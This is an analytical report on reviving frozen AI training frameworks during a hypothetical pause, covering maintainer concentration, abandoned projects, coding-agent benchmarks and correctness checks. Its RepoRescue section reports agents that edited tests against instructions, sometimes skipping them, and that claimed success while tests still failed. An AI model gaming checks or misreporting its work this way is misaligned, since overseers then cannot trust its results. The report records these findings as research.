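A truck factor of nine is probably too high for DeepSpeed, because a count over six years includes people who have moved on. Navigara, a commercial dashboard, lists only six engineers since January 2025 and attributes 33% of the commits to Tanaka. Ecosyste.ms lists 97 committers, so the two services must count differently, and neither figure deserves much weight. The commits are better evidence. Navigara's ten highest-scoring changes, all from 2026, are by Tanaka, Ruwase and Ma, who signed them with addresses at Anyscale, Snowflake and Intel, so a current truck factor of about three seems reasonable. The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation* lists 5,488 DeepSpeed contributors, but its definition includes people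 who have only opened an issue.

All four of Ruwase's changes in that top ten credit Cursor, an AI coding tool, as a co-author, so there may be parts of them that no person ever understood.

The Megatron-LM record is weaker. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / NVIDIA / Megatron-LM* lists far fewer commits than RepositoryStats counted later the same year, so it was probably out of date. Megatron-LM has expert groups and engineers on call, so the project could probably continue after losing more than four people. It would be hard to maintain without Nvidia, which employs the reviewers and runs the tests, so its truck factor is one when counted in companies.

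There is no comparable table of commits for torchtitan. In an early 2025 record from Ecosyste.ms, three people had opened 76 of the 230 issues, and one of them, Wanchao Liang, is now emeritus. tianyu-l merged both of the torchtitan pull requests described above and also wrote the new settings system. But four different people wrote the four torchtitan entries in PyTorch's log between June and September 2026. Three to six people is a plausible range, but this is closer to a guess than a measurement.

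Permission to publish is even more concentrated. Three accounts can release the DeepSpeed package on PyPI. One person's account can release PyTorch, torchtitan and torchtune, and another can release Megatron Core and Megatron Bridge, though other people may share that access. Someone without such an account who repaired a framework would normally have to publish the repaired version under a new name and tell users where to find it.

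The truck factor is most useful when people leave one at a time. A project can survive the loss of its leader if the others stay. PyTorch listed Soumith Chintala as lead maintainer in January 2026 and Alban Desmaison in June, and the project kept releasing new versions. A pause would give the maintainers of all three frameworks the same reason to leave within the same few months. Nine experts would offer little more protection than three, unless some stayed in related work, as PyTorch's staff would in scenario B.

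### What happened to earlier frameworks

Several training projects have already stopped or changed hands. One of them, Alpa, took code written for one chip and worked out how to split the model using a combination of data, pipeline and operator parallelism (a relative of tensor parallelism). According to the README that Ecosyste.ms reproduces, nobody actively maintains Alpa now, but its core algorithm is part of XLA, a machine-learning compiler that still has maintainers. XLA keeps the algorithm in a directory called "experimental" and does not include the rest of Alpa. The Alpa package is still available, but one of its examples requires exact versions of JAX and TensorFlow from 2021. Alpa's main author, Lianmin Zheng, went on to co-create SGLang, and another author, Zhuohan Li, co-created vLLM, both of which are programs for running trained models.

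Meta wrote metaseq to train its OPT models, the largest of which has 175 billion parameters. The repository was last edited in April 2024 and is now read-only, although the copy of its README on Ecosyste.ms still lists 16 maintainers. The models remained usable because developers made them work in other software. Hugging Face's library supports the sizes up to 66 billion parameters. For the largest, the README recommends Alpa, which is no longer maintained either. The README names no successor to the training code, but it links to the team's chronicles of training the 175-billion-parameter model, which record failures and restarts. Several of the maintainers, including Naman Goyal and Nikolay Bashlykov, co-wrote Meta's Llama 2 paper in 2023.

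FairScale, another Meta project, was a set of add-ons for large-scale training in PyTorch. Its most important method, FSDP, moved into PyTorch, and torchtitan now relies on it. The README in Ecosyste.ms describes the original version as a historical reference and a place for experiments. It lists tests with PyTorch 1.8 to 1.11, so a user on PyTorch 2.14 shouldn't expect the old code to run unedited. FairScale's tensor-parallel code began as a copy of Megatron-LM's, and its pipeline code came from a project at the Korean company Kakao Brain.

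The closure of torchtune, PyTorch's library for fine-tuning finished models, was more orderly. In 2025, ebsmothers, in *[IMPORTANT] The future of torchtune*, announced that the team was stopping active development immediately. The library then had 21 recipes and more than 150 contributors. The team promised critical bug fixes and security patches during 2025, kept its support channels open, and said it would carry the best features into a new library for training at larger scale. The team stopped because PyTorch wanted a different product, not for lack of contributors. Ecosyste.ms records 81 committers, none with more than 16% of the commits.

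By contrast, GPT-NeoX, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, is still being developed. As of May 2026, SourcePulse's *gpt-neox*, an automatically generated page, showed a commit within the previous week and five pull requests in a month. The stated requirements, PyTorch 1.8 to 2.0, look old for a project with recent commits, though the page may have copied them from outdated instructions. GPT-NeoX is built on Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed, so its small team has much less code to maintain than a full framework would need, but it depends on those two projects to keep up with new chips.

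### Whether the knowledge would survive a pause

These histories can be read as reassuring. The useful ideas outlived the repositories, often in a better form, and many of the developers kept doing similar work. Hardly anyone needs FairScale's original FSDP when PyTorch has a maintained version. Losing a particular framework might then matter little after a pause, since an engineer could start from whichever successor was in the best condition, or write a new one from the papers.

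In past cases, someone was always there to take over. The PyTorch and XLA teams had staff, chips and a reason to adopt the ideas, and the original developers were still around to answer questions. Even so, those teams took only the parts they wanted. Nobody took over Alpa's example scripts or metaseq's training code, because the field had newer code. During a pause, nobody would be writing replacements, and someone might later need the abandoned parts.

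These histories don't show which reading is right for a pause, because the rest of the field kept working in every case. They do suggest that the skills training shares with inference would last. Alpa's developers moved from training to inference, which also involves splitting models across GPUs and making communication fast. MIRI's draft would leave inference work legal, so people who can repair a matrix split or trace a slow NCCL call should remain easy to find.

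Skills that inference never uses are much more likely to be lost. Nobody running a finished model needs to shard optimiser state, resume a run on a different number of GPUs, or notice a gradient error that Adam masks. Even in scenario C, engineers would get no practice at very large runs. Former maintainers could relearn much of this, but the number who can be found and persuaded to return will fall every year.

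Some of the loss is preventable. An archivist can save issue threads, pull-request discussions, developers' logs and test results along with the repository, while the websites that host them still exist. The maintainers could also write down which combinations they trust and which tests they run by hand, ideally before they change jobs. Only Nvidia has the older internal reviews for Megatron-LM, and it would have little commercial reason to publish them.

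## Repairing frozen code with engineers and coding agents

After a long pause, the people reviving a frozen framework may never have worked on it. Coding agents, which are AI systems that read, edit and test code with little human help, could make up for some of the missing experience. In 2026 several research groups measured how well agents do related work, but none tested them on a training framework that had stopped working. The evidence comes from ordinary software that had broken and from training software that still worked.

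### The order of repair

The engineer starts with the original environment, ideally a stored container on the old type of chip, and runs the framework's own tests there. If they fail, something is wrong with the copy or the machine, and editing the code for newer software won't help. If they pass, the engineer can record the outputs and speeds for later comparison. This step can be difficult. In *RepoRescue*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild the old environments of 94 unmaintained Python projects, and only 47 both passed their tests there and failed them in a modern environment. Many old Python test suites fail even with the version of Python they were written for, because the packages they depend on have changed.

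The engineer then runs the same code and tests, unedited, in the new environment and notes what fails. Reading the code is not enough. *Environment-in-the-Loop* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function in the numerical library NumPy that kept its name and usage between versions 1 and 2 but changed its internal rules, causing an error that appears only when the program runs. It is a position paper with no experiment, but the NumPy case resembles the changes in PyTorch's rules for splitting tensors.

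Repairs should start at the lowest broken layer and move up. On a training machine, the first check is that the driver can start the GPU, then that a small CUDA program runs, then that PyTorch can multiply two matrices and NCCL can add results across two GPUs. The framework is worth starting only after these checks pass, first on one server and later on several. An engineer who starts with the framework may write a workaround there for a fault in NCCL, and the workaround may break once someone fixes NCCL. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of deep-learning software in which half of the dependency bugs showed up in a different package from the one that introduced them.

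Finally, the engineer reruns the original tests and compares the results with those from the old environment. The tests may need repairs too, because they call the same libraries as the framework.

Even experienced teams find diagnosis slow. Wen and colleagues cite figures from one company's training platform, where the software was maintained and staff used it every day. Failures serious enough to escalate took an average of 34.7 hours to diagnose, and engineers had to read logs by hand in 89.9% of 428 failures.

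### Old repositories in RepoRescue

RepoRescue is the published test closest to reviving frozen code. Lin and colleagues collected 193 Python and 122 Java repositories that passed their tests in an old environment but failed them in a modern one. Of the Python projects, 47 had no active maintainer. The other 146 were older snapshots of active projects, taken just before a maintainer fixed a compatibility problem. The most common cause of failure, in 113 of the Python repositories, was a change in another package's functions.

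Each agent received the repository and the failing environment, with no description of the problem. It could edit the source code but was told not to install anything or change the tests or the list of required packages. A repair counted as successful if no test failed and about as many tests passed as in the old environment. Lin and colleagues tried five combinations of a model and an agent program on the Python repositories. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 ran in Codex, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code.

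The best of the five systems restored 51.8% of the Python repositories, and 62.7% were restored by at least one system. A conventional tool called pyupgrade, which rewrites outdated code by fixed rules, restored 14.5%. But pyupgrade's score counts only changes to source code, while the agents sometimes edited the tests against instructions. Lin and colleagues therefore removed those edits and reran the tests. In a further experiment with two of the systems, they blocked such edits while the agent was working.

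| System | All edits kept | Test edits removed afterwards | Test edits blocked during the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 in Codex | 51.8% | 49.7% | Not tried |
| GLM-5 in Claude Code | 51.3% | 24.4% | 29.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 in Claude Code | 44.6% | 22.8% | 41.5% |
| Any of the five systems | 62.7% | 54.9% | Not tried |
| pyupgrade | Not reported | 14.5% | Not applicable |

The fair comparison with pyupgrade's 14.5% is therefore 49.7% for the best agent and 54.9% for all five.

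Much of the drop in the middle column comes from updates to the tests, not from cheating. Lin and colleagues judged that about 90% of the test edits were plausible updates, such as replacing an abandoned testing package, and that the other 10% bypassed the test, for example by skipping it. One project, cerberus, used an outdated package in both its source and its tests. The agents updated both, so when the researchers restored the old test, it no longer matched the new source and the repair failed. When Kimi K2.5 couldn't edit the tests, it wrote a small replacement for the missing package instead, and the old tests passed. Kimi could have repaired many of these projects without editing the tests, but it edited them because that was easier and allowed.

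The owner of a frozen framework would probably have to allow some edits to tests, since the human maintainers in the study changed tests in 9.9% of their compatibility fixes. But someone should read each of these edits, because an agent could make a failing loss check pass by loosening its tolerance.

The hardest repairs needed matching changes in many parts of a program. Lin and colleagues identified 14 repositories that needed such changes, all from among those that at least one system had repaired. GPT-5.2 repaired all 14, and no other system repaired more than two. Because the 14 were drawn only from successful repairs, GPT-5.2's perfect score is weak evidence of how it would do on hard cases in general. One of the 14, flexx, needed consistent changes to its event loop, its network connection and the link between its Python and JavaScript code. The weaker systems got some of these right,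 but their partial fixes didn't work together. Training frameworks can need the same kind of repair, because the code that splits a tensor, the code that averages its gradients and the code that saves it must be consistent with one another.

Among the repositories that no system repaired, 25 ended with at least 95% of their tests passing. Most of the rest either had C extensions that wouldn't compile or needed a redesign of how the whole program ran its tasks. The compilation failures suggest that DeepSpeed would also be hard to repair, because it compiles its own CUDA routines. Lin and colleagues estimate that in 32–76% of failed attempts, depending on the system, the agent declared success while tests were still visibly failing. In 30% of failed attempts, the agent had reached a much better state earlier and then lost it, so saving the agent's work after every test run would help.

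The Java results were better, with 88.5% of the repositories restored by at least one of three systems. Lin and colleagues had already updated the build settings, and Java's compiler reports many incompatibilities before the program starts. Python frameworks give fewer such warnings.

### Rescued packages in realistic use

Passing the old tests didn't guarantee a working program. Lin and colleagues took the 34 unmaintained Python packages whose tests passed after repair, installed each in a clean environment and used it as a customer might. Only 22 worked. Seven failed, for reasons such as a missing data file or a broken feature that the old tests had never covered. The other five were doubtful repairs, because some patches changed nothing relevant to the failure and some packages hadn't needed repair.

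A closer search for bugs in the 22 working packages found five in which the agent's repair had broken something the tests didn't cover. One repair, for instance, discarded the addresses of web pages that had failed to load. Another five had faults that the repair hadn't caused. That left 12 of the 34 with a relevant repair and no known problem, about a quarter of the original 47 unmaintained packages.

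One package, PyCG, which maps the calls between functions in a program, had two faults. It first crashed because a package it needed no longer existed. With that fixed, its 29 tests passed, but it crashed when another program called it. This happened because PyCG changes how Python loads modules, and newer versions of Python load some of their own modules later than before. The tests never created that situation. Similarly, a framework's test suite that covers only eight GPUs can miss faults that appear when the owner uses 10,000.

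### Dependency upgrades in DepBench

The DepBench benchmark in *Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) tests a narrower job, in which an agent must upgrade one package that a project depends on and repair whatever the upgrade breaks. Its 203 tasks come from real upgrades on GitHub in which an automatic tool changed the version number and a person then had to fix the code. Luo and colleagues kept a task only if the upgrade caused a failure, the developer's repair fixed it, and the repair didn't pass without the upgrade. The agents had an hour for each task and couldn't see the developer's fix or the new tests.

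The best of ten combinations of model and agent program, GPT-5.5 in GitHub's Copilot CLI, completed 100 of the 203 tasks (49.3%). Every combination failed the same 65 tasks. The agent program mattered about as much as the model, since GPT-5.5 completed only 70 tasks in Claude Code. The benchmark has just ten Python tasks, and the best combinations solved six of them.

Luo and colleagues also classified the 1,262 failed attempts, placing some in more than one category. The most common problem, found in 36.5% of them, was an incomplete migration, in which the agent updated only some of the affected code. In one project, an upgrade to a library for the code-hosting service GitLab changed identifiers from one integer type to another. Two agents updated the wrapper around the library but not a helper function that converted the identifiers back to the old type. In a training framework, the same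 mistake could leave checkpoints incomplete, as happened in DeepSpeed.

In another 31.5% of failures, the repaired program ran but did not behave as the new version requires. One task involved Gremlin, a database query language that used to return a result when a sum became too large and now reports an error. Two agents restored the old behaviour and failed the test. The owner of a frozen framework might want the old behaviour, because the training recipe was tuned on it. DepBench therefore somewhat understates how useful the agents would be for reviving old code.

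Better instructions helped agents a little. Luo and colleagues wrote a short guide telling agents to read the migration notes, search for every use of the old functions and test again after the last edit. With the guide, the number of tasks GPT-5.5 completed rose from 100 to 115 in Copilot CLI and from 99 to 105 in Codex.

Newer models have since replaced the ones tested in both studies. Luo and colleagues used one of the newer ones, GPT-6 Astra, to settle disagreements about why the older models had failed. Current agents would probably score higher, but how much higher is uncertain. Neither study tested code that runs on several GPUs. Luo and colleagues ran DepBench on a machine with 128 processor cores, and RepoRescue consists of general-purpose libraries.

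### Agents working on training code

The evidence from GPU software does not involve old code. *PithTrain* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, running in Claude Code on a server with eight H100s, added four published model designs to both Megatron-LM and torchtitan. It attempted each addition three times and succeeded every time. Median session times ranged from 47 to 89 minutes on Megatron-LM and from 50 to 141 minutes on torchtitan. Both frameworks worked when the agent started, and it had a reference implementation of each design to copy.

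The agent's difficulties would probably be worse on frozen code. In Megatron-LM, the command-line options it added clashed with ones the framework creates automatically, and Nvidia's compiled Transformer Engine crashed without a useful message, so the agent changed settings until something worked. In torchtitan, it spent much of its time on runs that exceeded the GPUs' memory. Larger codebases are also harder to repair. *PithTrain* counts about 149,000 lines of code in Megatron-LM, 167,000 in DeepSpeed and 38,000 in torchtitan.

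PithTrain is a training framework of about 11,000 lines, designed to be easy for agents to understand. It was faster than both Megatron-LM and torchtitan in four of five tests, on up to 32 GPUs. An owner might therefore do better to have agents write a small new framework than repair a large old one. Wen and colleagues mention ForgeTrain, a project in which an agent builds a training program that must match a trusted framework bit for bit at chosen points before the agent tries to speed it up. A frozen framework running in its original container could be that trusted reference, even if it were too slow or old for real use. Small tests wouldn't show whether the new framework could run for weeks on thousands of chips.

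Agents can also find the causes of failures in real training systems. Wen and colleagues report that agents at Amazon traced 61 training problems to their causes, working with an engineer who confirmed each finding and chose which critical changes to accept. Twenty-seven of the causes lay in packages beneath the framework, mostly Megatron-LM and the software that connects new models to it. In one case, a run on eight servers stopped because every GPU in its last pipeline stage requested hundreds of gigabytes of memory at once. The agent reproduced the error on one server in about three minutes and found that one operation's memory use grew with the square of the text length.

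Writing fast communication code is harder. *CommBench* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) tested models on 101 tasks such as adding up gradients across GPUs or routing tokens to experts. In a single attempt, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 57.4% of the tasks, but only 30.7% were also at least 95% as fast as an expert's version. With several attempts and feedback from failed runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 66.3% and 45.5% at about the same cost. Models did much better with common libraries such as NCCL than with specialised ones. Most old frameworks call NCCL, so agents could often get them running, but they would have more trouble with the custom routines that made DeepSeek-V3 training 32% faster in torchtitan.

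Code written by agents can also run slowly on a single chip. In *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026), six leading coding agents wrote GPU routines for 30 operations taken from a company's running AI service. The routines reached at most about 10% of the hardware's theoretical limit, mainly because the agents lacked specialist knowledge. In a case study, a separate agent with a library of expert notes and examples matched or beat hand-tuned routines. A departing maintainer's notes on which optimisations worked might therefore help an agent more than a new engineer with no time to read them.

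### From CUDA to AMD's ROCm

To run a framework on AMD chips, an agent has to translate the framework's CUDA routines for ROCm. ROCm deliberately imitates much of CUDA's design, so the simpler translations are fairly mechanical.

In January 2026, a Reddit user called johnnytshi reported porting an entire CUDA backend (the part of a program that runs on the GPU) to ROCm with Claude Code in about 30 minutes. The user said the only real problem was a difference in how the two platforms arrange data in memory. The user didn't say what kind of program it was, so this example doesn't show how an agent would handle hundreds of connected routines or whether the ported code ran fast.

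*AgentKernelArena* (Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more systematic benchmark. It comes from AMD, which also makes one of the agents tested. In 26 of the benchmark's tasks, agents convert PyTorch operations into routines for AMD chips. The published scores cover a different set of 44 tasks, in which agents speed up routines that already work on AMD's MI300X. Twenty of these routines are in HIP, AMD's version of the CUDA language, twenty are in Triton, and four are from rocPRIM, a library AMD has already tuned heavily.

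| Agent | HIP, average speed-up | Triton, average speed-up | rocPRIM, average speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEAKv3, AMD's own agent, with Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.04× | 2.75× | 1.20× |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.08× | 1.95× | 1.15× |
| Cursor with GPT-5.3 Codex | 3.06× | 0.99× | 1.06× |
| Cursor with Composer 2 | 1.34× | 0.98× | 0.95× |

Nearly every routine compiled and gave correct results, whichever agent wrote it. A few very large gains pull up the averages. Claude Code's median gain on the Triton routines was only 4%, and GEAKv3's was 31%. Agents therefore found easy improvements mainly in untuned code. Newly ported routines are usually untuned, so a frozen framework's owner might see gains nearer the top of the table. The scored tasks didn't include communication between GPUs.

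A larger example came in July 2026, when Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) reported in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* that Tom Brown, Anthropic's head of compute, had described using Claude over a weekend to get the company's internal inference software running on AMD hardware. This account is second-hand and concerns inference. AMD's own announcements are less specific. AMD confirmed that Anthropic was already using its MI355X chips and announced a multi-year collaboration in which engineers would use Claude to optimise programs for AMD chips and speed up the development of ROCm. Neither announcement describes an agent porting a training framework.

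Inference uses much of the same arithmetic as training, so Brown's weekend port is good evidence that agents can translate matrix routines and get a model running across AMD GPUs. It gives no evidence on whether they can handle the parts that only training needs, such as the backward pass and optimiser state. Anthropic's engineers also knew their own software and had a working version on other chips to compare the port with.

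AMD has published one result for training. It says AI-driven changes to its software made training 2.4 times faster on average than with ROCm 7.0. AMD measured this with Megatron-LM on eight MI355X chips, using three fairly small mixture-of-experts models. Megatron-LM already ran on those chips, so this was tuning rather than porting, and AMD doesn't separate the agents' contribution from its engineers'.

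According to Shan and colleagues, AMD's next chip, the MI455X, has a completely different instruction set from the MI355X and needs its own routines, whereas Nvidia's Rubin is very similar to Blackwell. Code frozen for one AMD generation might therefore need new routines for the next.

### Whether agents would be available during a pause

All of this assumes that the owner can use a good agent. Because MIRI's draft leaves inference legal, companies could keep selling access to the models they had when the pause began. In scenarios B and C, agents would therefore be at least as capable as they were then. They might improve even without new models, since better instructions alone let GPT-5.5 complete up to 15 more DepBench tasks.

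A model trained before the pause would have no training data on software released afterwards. Agents can partly make up for this, because they mostly learn about a new version by reading the installed code and running tests. The best combination in DepBench consulted documentation in only 18 of its 203 attempts. Agents can read PyTorch's source because it is public, but for closed libraries such as cuDNN they would depend on Nvidia's release notes and error messages.

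A stricter pause could restrict the strongest models, and one proposal would destroy the weights of several of them. Owners would then have to rely on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. RepoRescue tested three of these. One, Kimi K2.5, repaired 41.5% of the Python repositories when it couldn't edit tests. GPT-5.2 repaired 49.7% after the researchers removed its test edits, so losing the private models would have reduced repairs relatively little there.

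The gap is wider for communication code. In CommBench, the open-weight models Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 wrote correct code for about 30% of the tasks in one attempt, compared with 57.4% for GPT-5.5. The open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose from 19.8% to 41.6% after five rounds of correcting its own errors, at about a hundredth of GPT-5.5's price per attempt. The extra rounds didn't help with the hardest tasks or the specialised libraries, where the model lacked the necessary knowledge. Small specialised models could fill part of this gap. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) offers more than 64,000 tested examples of AMD GPU code, plus about 40,000 in Triton, for training compact models that organisations can run themselves.

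Governments could also let companies keep their best models but require the models to refuse work on training frameworks. A company can enforce such a rule on its own service, but not on weights that people have already downloaded. The restriction would slow law-abiding maintainers more than a government that was planning a breakout and had stored a capable model in advance.

A coding agent's software can rot too. Luo and colleagues could run only GPT models in Codex because later versions had dropped the interface that the other models needed. Someone archiving a framework should therefore also store an open-weight model, the program that runs the model and an agent program, all in containers that already work together.

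Maintainers could also write instructions for agents before they leave. In *PithTrain*, an agent checking that a change hadn't harmed training took 34 steps with a written procedure, down from 114 without one. According to the same paper, none of the three frameworks included procedures for recurring training tasks like this one.

Agents need chips to test their work, and this may limit them more than the rules on models. Shan and colleagues found that AMD's engineers were short of GPUs because one person can run dozens of agents that each need hardware. A single repair needs much less hardware. The longest median session in *PithTrain* used eight GPUs for 94 minutes, or about 13 GPU-hours, while MIRI's draft would allow roughly 5,600 without approval. An eight-GPU server would also fall below the draft's threshold for monitored facilities. An agent could therefore legally test most repairs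 on one machine, but not repairs for faults that appear only across hundreds of servers.

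## Checking that a revived framework trains correctly

Rescued Python packages often passed their old tests and then failed in real use. Training frameworks are especially prone to this, because a program that computes the wrong gradients can still finish and produce a model. The owner of a revived framework needs evidence that it trains correctly before paying for a large run.

Most faults are easier to notice. *A Comprehensive Study of Bugs in Modern Distributed Deep Learning Systems* (2025) examined 849 issues from DeepSpeed, Megatron-LM and Colossal-AI. Setup failures, memory problems and abnormal speed were the most common, and an engineer would normally see all three early. But 45.1% of the bug symptoms were unique to distributed frameworks, so tests on a single chip aren't enough.

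### Errors that raise no alarm

AuroraGPT, a project at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, trains language models on the Intel GPUs of the Aurora supercomputer. *Production Pre-Training at Scale* (Foreman, Nichols and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project's engineers moved to torchtitan from Megatron-DeepSpeed, a combination of the two older frameworks that no longer had active maintainers. They had to reproduce an old run with different code, which is close to what the owner of a revived framework has to do.

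One bug came from rounding. Training used bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that leaves gaps between the values it can store, and the gaps widen as the numbers grow. Just above 1.0 the gap is $2^{-7}$, or about 0.0078. The weights of the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a model, start at exactly 1.0, and each update to them was about 0.000016. The result rounded back to 1.0 every time, so these weights didn't change for more than 17,000 steps.

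Most other weights start close to zero, where the gaps are much smaller, so the rest of the model learned something and the loss curve looked reasonable. But the score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, stayed at about 27%, roughly what guessing gives. The engineers fixed the bug by storing the parameters in 32 bits and using 16 bits only for the arithmetic. A 20-billion-parameter model then went from 27% to 44% in 800 steps, although that run also used twice as many servers as the faulty one.

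The fix made 32-bit storage the default. A recipe that doesn't mention the storage format gets its framework's default, so the same recipe could train well in one version and badly in another. Torchtitan's switch to spmd_types in August 2026 also changed a default, and verl still uses the older method. *SPMD types in TorchTitan* (Pawakapan, 2026) reports that the two methods produce bitwise-identical numbers, so that change did no harm. An engineer can avoid problems from changed defaults by listing every setting in the old container, including those the recipe leaves out, and writing them into the new recipe.

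Gradients can also come out at the wrong size when the code combines them across chips. Suppose four GPUs hold identical copies of a normalisation weight and each processes a quarter of the text. Each GPU computes only its own part of the gradient, and the correct value is the sum

$$g = g_1 + g_2 + g_3 + g_4.$$

If the code omits the sum, each GPU updates its copy with a different number and the copies diverge. If all four GPUs process the same text, each already has the full gradient, and summing makes it four times too large. The same line of code can therefore be right in one layout and wrong in another. According to PyTorch (2026), in an update for its European conference, Megatron-style frameworks handle this with special operations that do nothing in the forward pass and add gradients in the backward pass, and misplacing one gives "silently incorrect derivatives."

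DeepSpeed's oversized expert gradients, which Adam masked, were an error of this kind. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook*, an account of training the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, mentions a tensor-parallelism bug that quietly damages training.

The clearest documented case of a faulty checkpoint is in DeepSpeed, where the files lacked slices of the model. A complete file can also load only partly. PyTorch has an option to ignore entries it can't match, for instance because a newer version has renamed a layer, and the affected parameters then keep their random starting values. This would usually make the loss jump, so someone would notice. Missing optimiser state is harder to spot, because Adam's running averages restart from zero and the loss may only wobble before it recovers.

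A framework can train correctly but report the wrong loss. An untrained model gives every token roughly the same probability, so its first loss should be near the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size. For AuroraGPT, that is $\ln 256{,}128 \approx 12.45$. After a change to torchtitan in April 2026, runs with two-way tensor parallelism reported a first loss of 1.07. The code had skipped the sum over 12 data-parallel processes, so the reported loss was a twelfth of the true loss, though the gradients and updates were correct. Foreman and colleagues note that the resulting curves looked reasonable, and someone with no earlier run to compare might have believed them.

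### Five checks, from cheapest to most expensive

| Check | Comparison | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| One chip | Every layer's outputs and gradients for one step of a small model, against the frozen container on an old chip | Differences no larger than rounding explains; first loss near the logarithm of the vocabulary size |
| One server | The same step split across eight GPUs, with each kind of parallelism alone and then combined, against the one-chip result | The same limits, with SGD as well as Adam |
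| Several servers | The same step across the network, then a few thousand more | The same limits, no hangs, and speed close to the framework's own record |
| Restart | A run that stops and resumes from a checkpoint, against an uninterrupted run | Identical losses on the same layout of chips; differences within rounding on another layout |
| Loss curve | A long run against a published one | A gap no larger than the variation between repeated runs, and similar benchmark scores |

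The hard part of the first few checks is deciding how much difference to accept. Different chips and libraries add numbers in different orders, which changes the last digits, and these discrepancies can grow from layer to layer. Developers often compare only the loss and accept a gap of a few percent, but this can be a slow way to find a bug. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Megatron-LM that made the program look up the wrong word embeddings (the numbers that represent each token) when tensor parallelism was on. The loss took 4,000 steps, or more than six hours, to differ from the correct run by 3%.

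TTrace measures the acceptable difference for each layer. It runs a small model twice on one GPU, the second time with the inputs altered by about the size of a rounding error. If $A$ and $B$ are the same block of numbers in the two runs, the relative difference is

$$\frac{\lVert A - B \rVert}{\lVert A \rVert},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squares. TTrace bases each layer's limit on these differences. It then runs the distributed version for one step with the same parameters and data, reassembles the slices, and flags every layer that exceeds its limit. To locate the fault, it can feed every layer the same inputs in both versions, so that an error in one layer doesn't spread to the next. Jiang and colleagues used it to detect 11 known bugs and three new ones in Megatron-LM.

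TTrace's user has to specify how the framework splits each tensor, which may take a while to work out from unfamiliar code. The method also misses any error that the reference shares. For example, AuroraGPT's normalisation weights would probably have stayed frozen on a single GPU too. That is a good reason to take the reference from the original container or from a run in 32-bit arithmetic.

Engineers can require an exact match when the chips and numerical libraries haven't changed. AuroraGPT's engineers run 50 steps in a deterministic mode after every update from torchtitan's main repository, and accept the update only if the results match bit for bit. This test caught the misreported loss immediately. PyTorch's developers applied the same standard to the August 2026 redesign of how torchtitan splits tensors. A framework moved to a new type of chip would almost certainly fail an exact comparison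 with its old outputs. Once it has passed the looser comparison, its owner can store the new outputs and check that later edits reproduce them exactly. Foreman and colleagues list an exact test that works across chip vendors among their open questions.

The optional checker in spmd_types can find misplaced sums before any of this. It reports an error when an operation wrongly combines tensors that are the same on every GPU, differ between GPUs or still need to be summed. According to Pawakapan, it can check a layout for many GPUs on one device by simulating the connections, and can be added to existing code without a rewrite. It checks how data moves between GPUs, so it would not have found the rounding bug.

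The restart check has to cover the data as well as the model. If a resumed run starts reading the data from the beginning again, the model trains on the same text twice and its loss may look better than it should. MaxText, another open framework, guards against this with a data loader documented in *OLMo numpy pipeline (dataset_type=olmo_grain)*. The loader calculates which record belongs to each step from the step number, a fixed seed and the data shard, so the checkpoint doesn't need to store the loader's position. MaxText includes a script that tests this by resuming a run.

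Restarts are routine in large runs. Foreman and colleagues cite Meta's figures for Llama 3 training, which had 419 failures in 54 days on 16,000 H100s, or about one every three hours. An 80-day run at that rate would restart about 620 times, so even a small error in resuming could add up.

### The Olmo 3 reproduction

Few published runs are suitable for the loss-curve check, because outsiders need the data, the settings and the training log. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released all of these along with the intermediate checkpoints. Ruisi Zhang's September 2026 test of torchtitan reproduced 23% of Olmo 3's pre-training loss curve in four days on 512 H100s, which comes to

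$$512 \times 4 \times 24 = 49{,}152 \text{ GPU-hours}.$$

These figures fit the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 rather than the 32-billion-parameter one. Ettinger and colleagues trained the smaller model on 5.93 trillion tokens at 7,700 tokens per second per GPU, which takes about 214,000 GPU-hours. The 49,152 GPU-hours are 23% of that, while the same share of the larger model's run would have taken about 180,000. Torchtitan therefore seems to have run about as fast as Ai2's own training code, which reached 43% of the chip's theoretical speed.

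Zhang's run covered about 1.36 trillion tokens in roughly 330,000 steps, about 80 times as long as the embedding bug in Megatron-LM took to show up in the loss. To match the curve for so long, torchtitan had to get the model design, learning rate, optimiser and gradient averaging right, or close enough that any error had no visible effect. Zhang also tested the model on other tasks during training, which guards against a fault like AuroraGPT's frozen weights.

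Whether the loss curves match also depends on details outside the framework. According to MaxText, Olmo's data files hold raw numbers, although their extension suggests NumPy's own format. Documents can run across the boundary between two training sequences, and the loader ignores the loss on sequences that repeat a short phrase 32 or more times. Without that filter, a correct framework could produce a different curve. In *Olmo 7B Replication*, Hall compared an earlier Olmo model with a copy that used a slightly different normalisation layer. A gap between their curves could come from the layer or from a bug.

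AuroraGPT gives an idea of how close the loss curves should be. After the same number of tokens, its 2-billion-parameter model had a loss within about 0.02 of the old framework's, a difference Foreman and colleagues considered within the normal variation between runs.

Several kinds of fault might appear only in the other 77% of Olmo 3's curve. Ettinger and colleagues gradually lowered the learning rate to a tenth of its peak. By my calculation from their schedule, it was still at about 85% of the peak when Zhang's run ended. Adam's updates shrink with the learning rate, so a rounding fault that leaves large updates intact might erase the small ones near the end. Faults that build up slowly, such as a memory leak, also have more time to appear in a full run, which would take over 17 days on 512 GPUs.

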